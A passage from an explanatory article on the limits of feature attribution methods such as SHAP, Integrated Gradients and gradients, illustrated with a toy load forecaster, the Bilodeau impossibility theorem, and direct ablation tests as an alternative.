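The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration near today's input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks are rich enough, but linear models are not. The baseline must also include values outside the region near today's input.

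The question is how the output responds when one input moves within a fixed distance of its present value and the others stay the same. The user has two possible answers, such as "the forecast rises with temperature" and "the forecast falls with temperature", and must choose between them from the attributions alone. Specificity is the lowest probability of choosing the first answer among all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the same for the second answer. The theorem states that

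specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee better results. This limit applies to two common uses of attribution: deciding whether to raise or lower an input to increase the output, and checking whether the output responds to an input at all near its current value.

The toy forecaster shows why. We can replace its temperature term, 0.3c, with one that rises from 0 to 0.6 as c goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 0.3 at c = 1. A slightly hotter day than today now lowers the forecast instead of raising it. But the term still contributes 0.3 today, so all nine scores stay the same, including those from leave-one-out, which the theorem does not cover, as well as those from IG and Shapley values.

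The gradient would show the difference, because it changes from 0.3 to −0.6. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can always show whether the output responds to a small enough change. They can fail to show whether it responds to a larger one, such as the large fall in a load needed to bring the toy forecast below its cap.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, ten for each dataset. They asked the same two kinds of question about changes of up to 10% of an input's range. SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the networks was a forecaster. The methods could do better on a nearly linear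 forecaster, since they all describe a linear model correctly.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem limits what a user can infer from attributions, but the user can still run the model again. To find out what would happen if tomorrow's temperature forecast were two degrees too high, an operator can lower it by two degrees and compare the results. To prepare for the loss of a sensor, the operator can insert whatever value the software would use in place of the missing reading. Both are forms of ablation, but the operator's question determines the replacement value, the size of the change and the horizon, whereas the researchers had to choose these themselves in the deletion tests above.

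Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated runs can detect whether a model responds to an input, if there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Their test tries random values of the input near its present value, and it never gives a false positive. If each trial has at least a 10% chance of revealing a response, 44 trials will find it about 99% of the time, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.01.

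Direct tests require many model runs when many inputs can change together. In an example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A week of hourly data has far too many cells for this approach, so an operator has to choose a few realistic changes to test. The operator can still use attributions to help decide which changes to try first.

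The problem shown by the theorem does not require a complex model, since the altered temperature term above has only one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that a simple additive summary cannot describe a highly nonlinear model, but it also shows that attribution can fail for very simple functions when a single group of inputs is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones, which would also help with redundant hours of load.

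Another reply is that attributions were never meant to measure the effects of small changes. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey argue that scores have meaning only relative to the assumptions that define them. On this view, temperature's score of 0.3 is correct in both versions of the toy forecaster because it describes the change from the baseline to today, and it is a mistake to read it as the effect of a slightly hotter day. This is a reasonable defence of the formulas, but it does not help users who relied on the scores to judge the effects of small changes.

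*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) defends SHAP in a similar way, noting that it correctly computes Shapley values for each model. According to the paper, the problem is relying on a single trained model when inputs are strongly correlated. It reports that the most important feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets, apparently when the model was retrained. Deletion tests and direct queries have the same limitation, because they can show how one forecaster uses its inputs but not whether the next version will use them the same way.
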